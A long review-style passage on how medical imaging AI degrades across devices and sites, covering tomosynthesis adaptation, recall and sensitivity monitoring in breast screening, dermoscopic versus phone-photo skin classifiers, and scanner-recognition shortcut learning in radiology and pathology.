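Lotter and colleagues tested several ways of adapting a model trained on 2D mammograms to tomosynthesis. They first applied the model to each slice and took the highest score in the stack. On 78 examinations with cancer and 519 without, the AUC was 0.865. They then used the model to select the most suspicious patches from all the slices, combined these into one image and trained the model further on such images. This raised the AUC to 0.947. Further training on the vendor's synthetic images gave 0.922, and averaging the predictions from both kinds of image gave 0.957.

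The first result may have been weak because each extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm. If 0.1% of healthy slices scored above a threshold and the slices were independent, 4.9% of healthy breasts imaged in 50 slices would produce a false alarm. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold set on single images could still be wrong for a stack.

The later versions also had other additional training, so adapting to tomosynthesis does not explain all of the difference between 0.865 and 0.947. The hospital that supplied the test stacks had contributed ordinary mammograms to the training data, and most of the stacks came from Hologic machines. The results show that a 2D model can be a good starting point for tomosynthesis, but not how it would perform on another vendor's stacks.

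### How sites find and correct the problem

A site can often detect a shift in scores within days, because the check doesn't require any cancer cases. If the share of healthy women flagged rises from 5% to 12.6%, a sample of about 100 women gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). Detecting a fall to 1.6%, which could mean the AI is missing cancers, takes about 200 women.

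The site needs to count recalls separately for each machine and software version. If five equally busy machines each flag 10% of women and one of them rises to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 14%. Ordinary weekly variation could hide that increase.

Kelly and colleagues reviewed recall rates after about two weeks and adjusted the thresholds, aiming for the system's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. At one service the system met that target, recalling 6.7% of women compared with the reader's 4.7%. At the other it still recalled 10.0% compared with the reader's 4.7%, so a threshold may need more than one adjustment.

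A site needs images from women with confirmed cancer to check whether the system still finds cancer, because it can't detect a loss of sensitivity from recall rates. Fewer than 1% of women in a screening round have a cancer that screening detects, so if their scores fall and those of healthy women stay the same, the recall rate hardly changes.

The next table assumes that the product normally finds 90% of cancers and that the test, again one-sided at the 5% level, has an 80% chance of detecting a loss. The last column uses Grampian's rate of about 30 women with screen-detected cancer per machine each year (450 women imaged on five machines over three years).

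| True sensitivity on the new device or software | Cancers needed | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 20 | 8 months |
| 80% | About 70 | Over 2 years |
| 85% | About 250 | Over 8 years |

These numbers apply only if the usual sensitivity of 90% is already known. A site that has to measure sensitivity on both the old and the new device needs about 160 cancers from each to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. With 35 cancers on the Philips machines in St. Gallen, the 95% interval for sensitivity at the shared threshold ran from 48% to 81%.

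Kelly and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each group of interest, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. They estimate that finding this many cancers would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their own data, about 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

Sites can reduce the work by including all the women with cancer in their archives but only some of the healthy women. The Swedish researchers compared 40,896 examinations from one year with a sample of 5,201 from the same year. After they gave the healthy women in the sample more weight, the two sets produced very similar estimates. Both sets contained the same 867 cancer examinations, so this method saves storage and computing but doesn't reduce the number of cancers needed.

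Archived cancer examinations also have to come from the machine and software now in use. In Grampian, Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer examinations from one upgraded machine because the original sample had too few. Mixing vendors is even riskier. In the Swedish study, setting thresholds using cancers from GE machines and healthy women from Philips machines increased false positives on a representative mixture by 59–137%.

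Setting a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate takes fewer resources than measuring sensitivity. About 1,800 healthy women are enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point. This recalibration assumes that the scores of women with cancer have shifted by about as much as those of healthy women, so the site still needs to check sensitivity later. Makers of retinal products similarly retest their software on new cameras.

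Rescaling the scores is an alternative to changing the threshold. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* describes separate models for each manufacturer that estimate how much of the breast is dense tissue. Their estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with those of an established program, but could still be on a different scale. The researchers therefore published a slope and intercept for converting them, so that one cutoff can apply to every manufacturer.

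These checks can be hard to carry out. In a later Grampian study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women in 2023. They paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study because of the earlier jump in recalls. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals, so they used thresholds based on the older local data.

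Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. Sampling error alone does not explain the difference, but the patients, Mia and possibly the Hologic software had changed since then. The thresholds still worked well enough to be useful. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but routine screening had not recalled, and they called back only 55, which avoided hundreds of unnecessary recalls. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancer routine screening had found.

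De Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring AI with realistic breast phantoms, test objects that a machine can image repeatedly. Because the object stays the same, a change in the image must come from the equipment or the way staff use it. But a phantom can't show how many real cancers a product would miss, and vendors' software may process images of it differently from images of breast tissue.

A more direct test would process the same women's exposures with both the old and the new software and compare the AI's scores. Few clinics could do this, because they rarely keep the unprocessed images. The test would also miss any change in dose. A clinic could instead upgrade one machine first and watch its recall rate before upgrading the rest. This is safer than upgrading them all at once because, as Mackenzie and colleagues warn, a clinic sometimes can't reverse an upgrade.

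## Skin lesion classifiers on dermoscopic and smartphone images

Software that looks for skin cancer may receive pictures from a specialist's dermatoscope, a clinic's camera or any model of phone, whereas a breast screening service can list every machine it uses. The same mole can look very different in pictures from each of these devices.

### How the two kinds of image differ

Glare from the surface of the skin hides much of the structure beneath it. A dermatoscope lights the lesion, typically magnifies it about ten times, and removes most of the glare. Some dermatoscopes do this by pressing a glass plate against the skin over a film of gel or liquid. Others use polarized light and a filter that blocks light reflected straight off the surface. The clinician can then see patterns of pigment and small blood vessels in the deeper layers.

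A phone photograph shows much less of this structure and varies in many more ways. *Beyond Blur* (2026) lists differences in resolution, lighting, focal distance, angle and background clutter. Phones also adjust colour and sharpness automatically, and the adjustments differ between makers. A lesion photographed from 30 cm covers about a quarter as many pixels as it does from 15 cm, so much of its detail is lost. Wei, Tada and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, point out that people easily ignore blur, scale bars and surgical pen marks, but that all of these can affect a model's predictions.

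Ordinary photographs have the advantage of showing a lesion's elevation, ulceration and geometry (*Graph-Based Intercategory and Intermodality Network for Multilabel Classification and Melanoma Diagnosis*, 2021). In *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography* (Argenziano, 2026), 283 human readers diagnosed 1,567 lesions. They recognised 85.0% of the malignant lesions from dermoscopic images alone and 74.2% from close-up photographs alone, but specificity was lower with the dermoscopic images (66.8% compared with 71.9%). If a model finds fewer cancers on ordinary photographs, this may be partly because they contain less information.

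### Repeated photographs and simple alterations

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained four models to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. Each model averaged the predictions of five networks. Model A was trained on all the training images, Model B on dermoscopic images only, Model C on ordinary photographs only, and Model D on ordinary photographs taken at one San Francisco clinic.

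The researchers used seven test sets. Three contained only images selected for high quality, and the other four came from everyday care at two San Francisco medical centres. Dermatologists had read three of the seven sets, and Model A did about as well on those as the average dermatologist. The results below are for Model A, but the other models gave similar ones.

Clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles or at different magnifications. One test set came from consecutive patients whose doctors had sent photographs to a dermatologist for a remote opinion, and 79 of its lesions had more than one image. For 24 of these lesions (30%), Model A predicted melanoma on one image and a nevus on another, so at least one prediction for each lesion was wrong.

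The researchers also rotated and flipped single images and changed their brightness and contrast. In the same test set, these alterations changed the prediction for 16 of 101 lesions. Across the test sets, they led to a false positive or false negative for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In some of these cases, the model was wrong on the original image and right on the altered copy.

Most score changes were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points on the three sets that dermatologists had read. A small change reverses the classification only when the score is near the operating threshold, which was a 20.9% probability of melanoma for the remote-opinion set. A lesion that scores 20% on one image and 22% on another is classified differently each time. Any system with a cutoff will have some such reversals. A reversal from 5% to 60% would be more worrying, so a stress test should report the size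 of the changes as well as the number of reversals.

Young and colleagues were surprised by how much rotation and the other alterations affected the predictions, because the training had included rotated, brightened and darkened copies of the images. They suggest that training can cover only some of the endless ways to alter an image. The model was also overconfident on the remote-opinion set. Its probabilities implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%, even though the researchers had calibrated it on other images.

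The share of lesions with mixed predictions depends on how many photographs each lesion has. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misclassifying any one photograph, independently of the others. A lesion with two photographs would then get mixed predictions 18% of the time, and a lesion with four would get them 34% of the time. Two studies can therefore be compared on this measure only if they use similar numbers of photographs per lesion. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval for the 30% figure runs from about 21% to 41%.

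Photographing the same lesion repeatedly is still one of the easiest realistic stress tests to run, because it requires no new device and testers can count contradictory predictions even before a biopsy has settled the diagnosis. But a model that labels every lesion benign would produce no contradictions, so testers also have to measure accuracy.

### Do artificial and real changes give the same answer?

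In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, a German-led group, Maron, Schlager and colleagues, built two test sets from 319 dermoscopic images of 194 melanomas and 125 nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. One set contains images artificially degraded to imitate poor quality. The other contains series of small changes to the images, to measure how stable a model's predictions are. The group keeps the correct diagnoses private, so developers must submit their predictions for scoring. All four network designs the group tested were vulnerable to both kinds of change.

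In the group's other 2021 paper, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues tested three network designs on two sets with several images of each lesion. One set contained images that a computer had rotated or zoomed, and the other contained different real photographs of the same lesions. All three designs gave unstable predictions on both sets.

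They then tried three remedies: extra data augmentation, averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each test image, and anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing smooths the signals inside a network before the network shrinks them, so that a shift of one pixel has less effect. The remedies helped more on the artificial changes than on the real photographs, so a developer who checked only the artificial set would have overestimated the benefit. A possible explanation is that real photographs differ in several ways at once, such as angle, focus and lighting, while the remedies deal mainly with simple shifts and rotations.

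These results do not show whether the artificial and real tests rank models in the same order. The main finding was that every design was affected, and there were very few designs to rank. Two random orderings of three models match one time in six, and those of four models match one time in 24, so even perfect agreement between the tests would have been weak evidence. A useful comparison would need dozens of models, preferably including retrained copies of the same design.

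### From dermoscopic collections to phone collections

Repeated photographs mostly capture ordinary variation in how people take pictures. Switching from a dermatoscope to a phone changes the images much more, and developers often do not test for it. Oyedeji's *Clinical and dermoscopy image-based deep learning models for skin lesion diagnosis* describes dermoscopic images as the main driver of model development in recent decades. Most of the skin cancer models in the review *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) had not been tested on smartphone images.

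Many developers train on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) described it in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* and released it through the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). PAD-UFES-20, a commonly used collection of smartphone images from Brazil, has 2,298 photographs of 1,641 lesions, according to *GAMF-Net* (2026), which warns that researchers must not split one patient's images between the training and test data.

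Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models on dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and tested them, without further training, on smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. The AUC was roughly 0.8 on held-out ISIC images and notably lower on the smartphone photographs. It also fell, though by less, on dermoscopic images from another collection, Derm7pt.

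The Derm7pt images did not come from phones, so phones cannot explain the loss on that dataset. Part of the loss on PAD-UFES-20 may likewise have occurred on any new collection. The rest could be due to the phones or to differences in the lesions and labels.

The lesions differed a great deal between datasets. Of the 1,179 PAD-UFES-20 cases in the study, 71% were malignant, compared with 29% in Derm7pt. Changing that proportion alone does not affect AUC, but changing the types of lesion does. Many of the cancers in phone collections are basal cell carcinomas, which are common, slow-growing and often not pigmented, while a dermoscopic collection may consist mostly of moles.

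Studies also label the same condition differently. Actinic keratosis is a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that occasionally becomes cancer. Raumanns and colleagues counted it as benign in PAD-UFES-20, whereas *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) groups it as pre-malignant in HAM10000. If a model is trained to flag these patches and then tested in a study that counts them as benign, its specificity will fall regardless of the camera.

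Biopsy rates can also affect a model's AUC. Biopsies confirmed just over half of the lesions in HAM10000, and the labels for the others came from follow-up, expert agreement or a microscope that images living skin. Raumanns and colleagues used only biopsied lesions from PAD-UFES-20. Doctors usually biopsy a benign lesion because it looks suspicious, so biopsied benign lesions are harder to tell from cancer. Suppose a model scores a random cancer above an obviously harmless mole 98% of the time and above a suspicious one 80% of the time. Its AUC would be 0.89 on a collection with equal numbers of each kind of mole, and 0.80 on one with only suspicious moles. A change in biopsy policy could therefore lower the AUC by 0.09 even if the device stayed the same.

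### The same lesions in both kinds of image

Paired images avoid most of these problems. Three public collections have both a dermoscopic image and an ordinary photograph of each lesion. Derm7pt is the oldest, and Raumanns and colleagues used only its dermoscopic images. *MILK10k* (2025) contains pairs from five centres, and 95.7% of its lesions were biopsied or excised. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection in which the camera distance also varies.

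| Collection | Kind of image | Size | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | 10,015 images | 67% nevi, 11% melanoma, 5% basal cell carcinoma |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Phone | 1,641 lesions | 71% malignant (biopsied cases used in the transfer test) |
| Derm7pt | Both | 1,011 lesions | 29% malignant |
| MILK10k | Both | 5,240 lesions | 14% nevi, 9% melanoma, 48% basal cell carcinoma |
| MIDAS | Both, with photographs from two distances | 1,290 lesions | 22% nevi, 9% melanoma, 20% basal cell carcinoma (biopsied lesions) |

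The MILK10k percentages are for the training lesions that *JI-ADF* (2026) lists. Basal cell carcinomas make up 5% of HAM10000 but 48% of MILK10k, and differences like this can make a comparison between HAM10000 and another collection misleading.

For MIDAS, staff at two American health systems photographed each lesion with a dermatoscope and with an iPhone, iPod or iPad at 15 cm and 30 cm, without flash. Chiou and colleagues then ran existing models on the biopsied lesions with the developers' original settings. DeepDerm's results are the most informative because it had trained on both kinds of image. It found 37% of malignant lesions on dermoscopic images, 30% on photographs from 15 cm and 17% on photographs from 30 cm.

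Moving the phone closer therefore helped DeepDerm more than replacing it with a dermatoscope. The gain from the dermatoscope was smaller than the 11-point difference between the two kinds of image for Argenziano's human readers. Seven points is also a modest difference, and counting the cancers that DeepDerm found in only one image of a pair would show how much of it was due to chance. The model missed most cancers in every kind of image, often because it mistook them for inflammation, so better phone photos would not make it safe to use.

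ModelDerm was trained only on ordinary photographs, and it did worse on the dermoscopic images of these lesions than on the photographs. Dermoscopic images are more informative to people, so the model probably did worse because it had not been trained on them. This is the best evidence here that an unfamiliar kind of image by itself worsens a model's performance, though the usual worry is about the opposite change, from dermoscopy to photographs.

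Models also performed worse on MIDAS when the kind of image stayed the same. ModelDerm's AUC was 0.68 on the ordinary photographs, down from 0.86 in its earlier validation. A model trained on HAM10000 kept a sensitivity of about 58% for malignant lesions on MIDAS dermoscopic images, but its specificity fell from 93.3% to 77.5%. ADAE, another dermoscopic model, detected 96.9% of melanomas but wrongly flagged 87% of the other lesions. Its developers intended it for lesions that a doctor already suspected were melanoma, and MIDAS covers a much wider range.

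The phone photos in MIDAS were probably taken under near-ideal conditions. Trained staff took the pictures at fixed distances, with devices from one manufacturer. Only 13 images in the main analysis came from patients or their family doctors, so MIDAS can't show how well a model would work on photos that patients send in from home.

MILK10k is larger, but its official test, ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, does not compare devices. It supplies both images of each lesion together, which rewards models that combine them well. A researcher could test the effect of the device by running one model on each image separately and counting how many diagnoses change. The 479 test lesions in *JI-ADF* would be enough to detect a large effect, but too few to measure it for each rare diagnosis.

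### Should a dermoscopic model accept a phone photograph?

Young and colleagues' Model B was trained only on dermoscopic images, but it matched dermatologists on ordinary photographs, as an earlier model from another group had done. This gives some reason to think that such a model could work on phone pictures. However, the task was only to separate melanomas from nevi, and the dermatologists had to judge from a photograph alone, without examining the patient. The result therefore does not show that the model would be safe on phone pictures of every kind of lesion.

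It is safer for a dermoscopic model to reject phone photographs until its developer has tested it on them, ideally with paired images. Even if the model performs well, the developer still has to check the threshold. Young and colleagues needed a threshold of 20.9% to match the dermatologists' sensitivity on the remote-opinion set and 31.0% on a set of high-quality dermoscopic images. Different dermatologists read the two sets, which may explain some of the difference, but a single threshold might not have suited both.

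Developers can't rely on the model's own confidence to decide what to reject. Young and colleagues showed Model A images of actinic keratosis and of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, neither of which it had seen in training. It was about as confident on these as on melanomas. They also trained versions that could decline to answer, but these rejected the unfamiliar diagnoses no more often than melanomas. The study tested unfamiliar diseases rather than unfamiliar kinds of image, but a model that fails to detect the former may well fail to detect the latter.

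A separate check before the classifier is more promising. Dermoscopic images and phone photographs usually look so different that a small network should be able to tell them apart. A check designed for another purpose may not separate them. ModelDerm first looks for a lesion, and it failed to find one in only 98 of the 3,162 MIDAS images. Even if all 98 were dermoscopic, more than 90% of the dermoscopic images still reached a classifier that had never been trained on such images.

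Image quality needs a separate check, because a phone photograph can be the right kind of image and still be useless. *Beyond Blur* assesses photographs by whether the skin's fine texture is visible, using a network that takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 12 mini. The paper also found that some apparent errors were borderline cases on which clinicians' judgements varied. Wei and colleagues cite a survey of 191 skin imaging apps, in which 57% had at least one feature to improve picture quality but few had more than one.

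Rejecting images has drawbacks, as it does in retinal screening. A phone user with no dermatologist nearby gets no answer, and the clinic may have an extra appointment. An app can reduce these problems by immediately prompting the user for a closer or sharper picture, but it can't request a dermoscopic image from a patient at home.

The alternative is to train one model on both kinds of image. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) describes PanDerm, a large network built for several kinds of skin image, including microscope slides. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a 2026 comparison on realistic cases. PanDerm chose the right diagnosis 72.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for an older network and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy. This is clear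 progress, but the figures don't separate phone photographs from dermoscopic images.

Adding more kinds of input does not always improve accuracy. HMP Global (2026) reports that a multimodal model in the same comparison was less accurate than its single-input version. Chiou and colleagues had a better result when they combined ADAE's output for the dermoscopic image with ModelDerm's output for the photographs. On moles and melanomas, the best combination had an AUC of 0.86, with a wide 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.94. Such a system needs a dermatoscope, so a patient with only a phone could not use it. The developer would need to report results for the photograph alone, along with the share of photographs that the system rejects.

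## Networks that recognise the scanner or hospital, and when this causes errors

A network that can tell a phone photograph from a dermoscopic image is a useful filter for a skin classifier. The same ability can cause errors if a diagnostic model uses it to predict disease. If most of the training scans from one machine show cancer, a model can score well by recognising the machine, without learning much about cancer. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

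### How easily models recognise the source

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network to identify the source of each X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images.

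An obvious clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, which often differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without the marker. In a sample of 100 NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up subtle differences in exposure, processing or compression.

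The researchers also trained a network to separate Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department. It made no errors on 6,254 test images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department. They later found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and that the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Nobody on the team had noticed this until they looked through the images by hand.

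*Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder test, using brain MRI. The researchers took equal numbers of people from two British studies, 592 in total, matched for age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. The researchers then applied standard steps to make the scans comparable: removing the skull from the images, correcting uneven brightness, aligning the brains and rescaling the intensities.

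A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, still identified which study a scan came from for 97.0% of people, compared with 50% for guessing. Stretching every brain image to a standard size raised this to 98.8%. Even with grey matter maps, which software computes from the scans, accuracy was 80.2% to 96.6%.

Konz and Mazurowski (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs*, predicted scanner settings from breast MRI slices collected at Duke University. On about 2,000 slices from new patients, their network identified the manufacturer (GE or Siemens) with 99.7% accuracy, the scanner model (eight options) with 97.8% and the field strength with 98.2%. It was less accurate for the type of contrast agent (84.7%). Some settings tend to occur together, so the network may have inferred one from another.

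### When recognition leads to errors

A shortcut causes errors only when the image features reveal the device, the prediction depends on that information, and the link between device and disease changes once the model is in use. If Mount Sinai's patients continue to have more pneumonia than NIH's, raising the pneumonia estimate for every Mount Sinai image will often make a model's predictions more accurate. The model will make errors if the mix of patients changes or if a hospital with healthier patients buys the same machines.

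An invented example shows how much a shortcut can inflate a model's measured performance. Two hospitals each examine 1,000 patients, and 300 patients at the first hospital and 20 at the second have the disease. A model ignores the anatomy and gives everyone at the first hospital a score of 1 and everyone at the second a score of 0.

A random diseased patient comes from the first hospital 93.8% of the time (300/320), and a random healthy one comes from the second 58.3% of the time (980/1,680). The diseased patient therefore scores higher in 54.7% of pairs and ties in another 42.7%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.547 + 0.427/2, or 0.76. Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5.

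Zech and colleagues found an even stronger effect in real data. In their dataset, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on a single hospital's images did about as well on that hospital's images, reaching 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH.

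The same jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues report that this was significantly lower than its 0.931 on the pooled test set, but it was slightly higher than the network's AUC within either training hospital. It was also higher than the AUCs of the single-hospital networks in Indiana (0.756 and 0.725). Much of the apparent drop therefore arose because the pooled test set had inflated the original score. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all of its results are imprecise.

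A second experiment gives better evidence of actual harm. The researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
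| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every network trained on an unequal mixture scored higher on familiar data and lower on the Indiana data than the network trained on the balanced mixture. The size of the Indiana drop is uncertain because the intervals overlap and all five results are based on the same 39 cases. The rise in scores on familiar data is much clearer.

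The usefulness of a shortcut depends on how strongly the source of an image is linked to disease, as well as on how accurately a network recognises that source. Mount Sinai's two departments could be told apart perfectly, but their pneumonia rates were fairly close, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Most of the portable X-rays also came from the wards. Predicting pneumonia from the department alone would therefore give an AUC of only about 0.51, so this shortcut would help a model very little.

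Glocker and colleagues trained classifiers to tell women's brains from men's, and controlled how closely sex was linked to the study each scan came from. With equal numbers of women and men from each study, accuracy was 82.6%, similar to the results within a single study. When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, accuracy rose to 94.6%. It reached 99.0% when the researchers also stretched the brains to a standard size. Another classifier, trained to identify the study, was right 98.8% of the time on brains processed this way, so the sex classifier could have scored almost as well by recognising only the study.

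### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for device information with a probe. They freeze a trained model and train a small classifier to predict the scanner or site from the model's features. A high score shows that the features contain this information, but not that the model's diagnosis depends on it or that the model learned it during training.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether training causes networks to recognise the site. The study used brain scans of 546 people from six sites and scored how well a probe identified the site, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.95 for a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.93 for one pretrained on CT, and 0.96 for an untrained network with random weights.

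A probe applied directly to the scan, without a network, scored 0.95 even though the scan had been shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid. The site must therefore be visible in very coarse properties of the scan, which nearly any network will preserve. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the result, but people at different sites may still have differed in other ways, such as how much they moved.

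Rahbar recommends that researchers also run every probe on an untrained network and on the raw images. This takes little extra work and would prevent many wrong conclusions about what pretraining adds. A low probe score can also mislead, because a simple classifier can miss information that the features encode in a more complicated form.

To find out whether a model uses the device, a tester has to run an experiment, for example by changing how the disease is divided between hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did, or by scanning the same patient or slide on another device to see whether the prediction changes. Without such an experiment, the simplest check is to report the AUC within each hospital beside the pooled AUC. A large gap doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because a model that detects disease will also rank patients from a high-prevalence hospital higher on average. But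 it does mean that the pooled AUC is a poor guide to performance in any one hospital.

Features can reveal the site without causing many errors. Rahbar trained a decoder, which turns features into outlines, on top of the frozen brain network, using scans from two sites. It reached a Dice score of 0.84 at other sites. The reference outlines came from SynthSeg, a program designed to cope with different scanners, so the score measures agreement with SynthSeg's outlines rather than an expert's.

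### Whether easy recognition means a large loss

A model can also fail on a new scanner without having learned a shortcut, because the disease looks different in that scanner's images. Guo and colleagues mostly measured this kind of failure. They divided each of seven public datasets into two groups by manufacturer, trained a separate model on each group and tested both models on both groups. A model trained only on GE scans can't learn to use the manufacturer as a clue to the disease, because the manufacturer is the same for every patient.

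The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. On images from the other group, AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The paper counts fourteen settings, but its results table appears to list only thirteen, with no row for a kidney CT model trained on Siemens scans.

The largest loss was in detecting prostate tumours on MRI. A model trained on Siemens scans fell from an AUC of 0.791 on Siemens scans to 0.505, almost exactly chance, on scans from other makes. The model trained on other makes fell only from 0.692 to 0.657 when tested on Siemens scans. The scanners may not explain all of the difference between these two drops, because each drop compares two different groups of patients and the Siemens test scans may have been easier.

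Comparing the two models on the same test scans is fairer. The next table rearranges some of the results to allow this, with standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Test images | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.033 | 0.657 ± 0.089 | −0.134 |
| Prostate MRI, other makes | 0.692 ± 0.061 | 0.505 ± 0.074 | −0.187 |
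| Breast MRI, GE | 0.836 ± 0.085 | 0.796 ± 0.086 | −0.040 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.138 | 0.764 ± 0.138 | −0.027 |
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 3 | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | −0.097 |
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 5 | 0.917 ± 0.071 | 0.880 ± 0.030 | −0.037 |
| Lung CT, GE | 0.932 ± 0.038 | 0.895 ± 0.060 | −0.037 |
| Lung CT, other makes | 0.943 ± 0.022 | 0.900 ± 0.071 | −0.043 |

The two prostate losses are now much closer together. The paper's appendix also describes the opposite difference between directions, with the Siemens model transferring well, so there is little reason to rely on this difference. For breast MRI, the spread between runs is larger than the loss.

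The ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT is also uncertain. Without the prostate data, the average change for MRI would be −0.034, which is smaller than the change for X-ray, and the X-ray figure comes from a single hospital's dataset. Small losses in CT are plausible because of its standard scale, but seven datasets are too few to separate the effects of image type and task. The two groups in a dataset may also contain different kinds of patients.

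How easily a network can identify a scanner is a poor guide to the size of these losses. A small network can identify the manufacturer of a CT scanner, yet Guo and colleagues found little loss in CT. Their breast MRI result is more direct evidence, because it comes from the same Duke collection in which Konz and Mazurowski identified the manufacturer 99.7% of the time. When the task was to judge the stage of a cancer, training on a different manufacturer's images lowered AUC by only 0.03 to 0.04.

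The loss was apparently much larger when Konz and Mazurowski trained separate GE and Siemens models to recognise slices containing a tumour. Their GE model was right on 80% of GE images and their Siemens model on 72% of Siemens images. The overall figures imply that each was right on only about half of the other manufacturer's images. They measured accuracy, which depends on a threshold, so resetting the threshold might recover part of the loss. Still, the consequences were very different even though both studies used largely the same images and manufacturers.

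Glocker and colleagues found a similar result. When they trained the sex classifier on one study and tested it on the other, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than when the training data also came from the test study. After they stretched the brains to a standard size, the loss was 7 points in one direction and 16 in the other, although accuracy at recognising the study had risen by less than two points. Stretching removes differences in brain size, a clue that works on any scanner, so the classifier had to rely more on details that did not transfer between studies.

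*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021) tested models that find dividing cells on microscope slides. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cells and false alarms, was 0.683 on the scanner used for training and 0.325 on a different one. Here too, a standard measure of how easily a classifier can separate two sets of images did not reflect the losses.

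Training on a few images from the new scanner can help when a model performs much worse on that scanner. Guo and colleagues found that this helped noticeably with prostate MRI but little with CT. Adding random noise to the training images helped with neither.

### One slide on several scanners

In *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the company Lunit scanned ten regions from each of 48 slides on five devices. When they plotted the colours and features of all 2,400 images together, images from different scanners overlapped heavily. When they plotted how each image differed from the same region on a reference scanner, the features separated clearly by scanner. Someone testing without paired images could therefore have concluded that the scanners hardly differed.

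Their model for outlining cancer also gave different results on different scanners. Its outlines of the same tissue had an average Dice agreement of 0.85 between pairs of scanners, and 0.76 for the worst pair.

In a larger test that included diagnoses, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices (*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*). They compared 13 pathology foundation models, which turn small pieces of a slide into features for other programs to use, and one network pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained classifiers on each model's features to predict tumour grade and three laboratory markers, using slides from a separate American collection.

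Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, which gave the study a control. Most models produced nearly the same features for a slide on both, although Virchow's features partly separated the two devices. The features differed much more between a Grundium and a Philips scanner. The researchers took each slide's features from one of these two scanners and looked for the slide with the most similar features on the other. The match was the same physical slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2.

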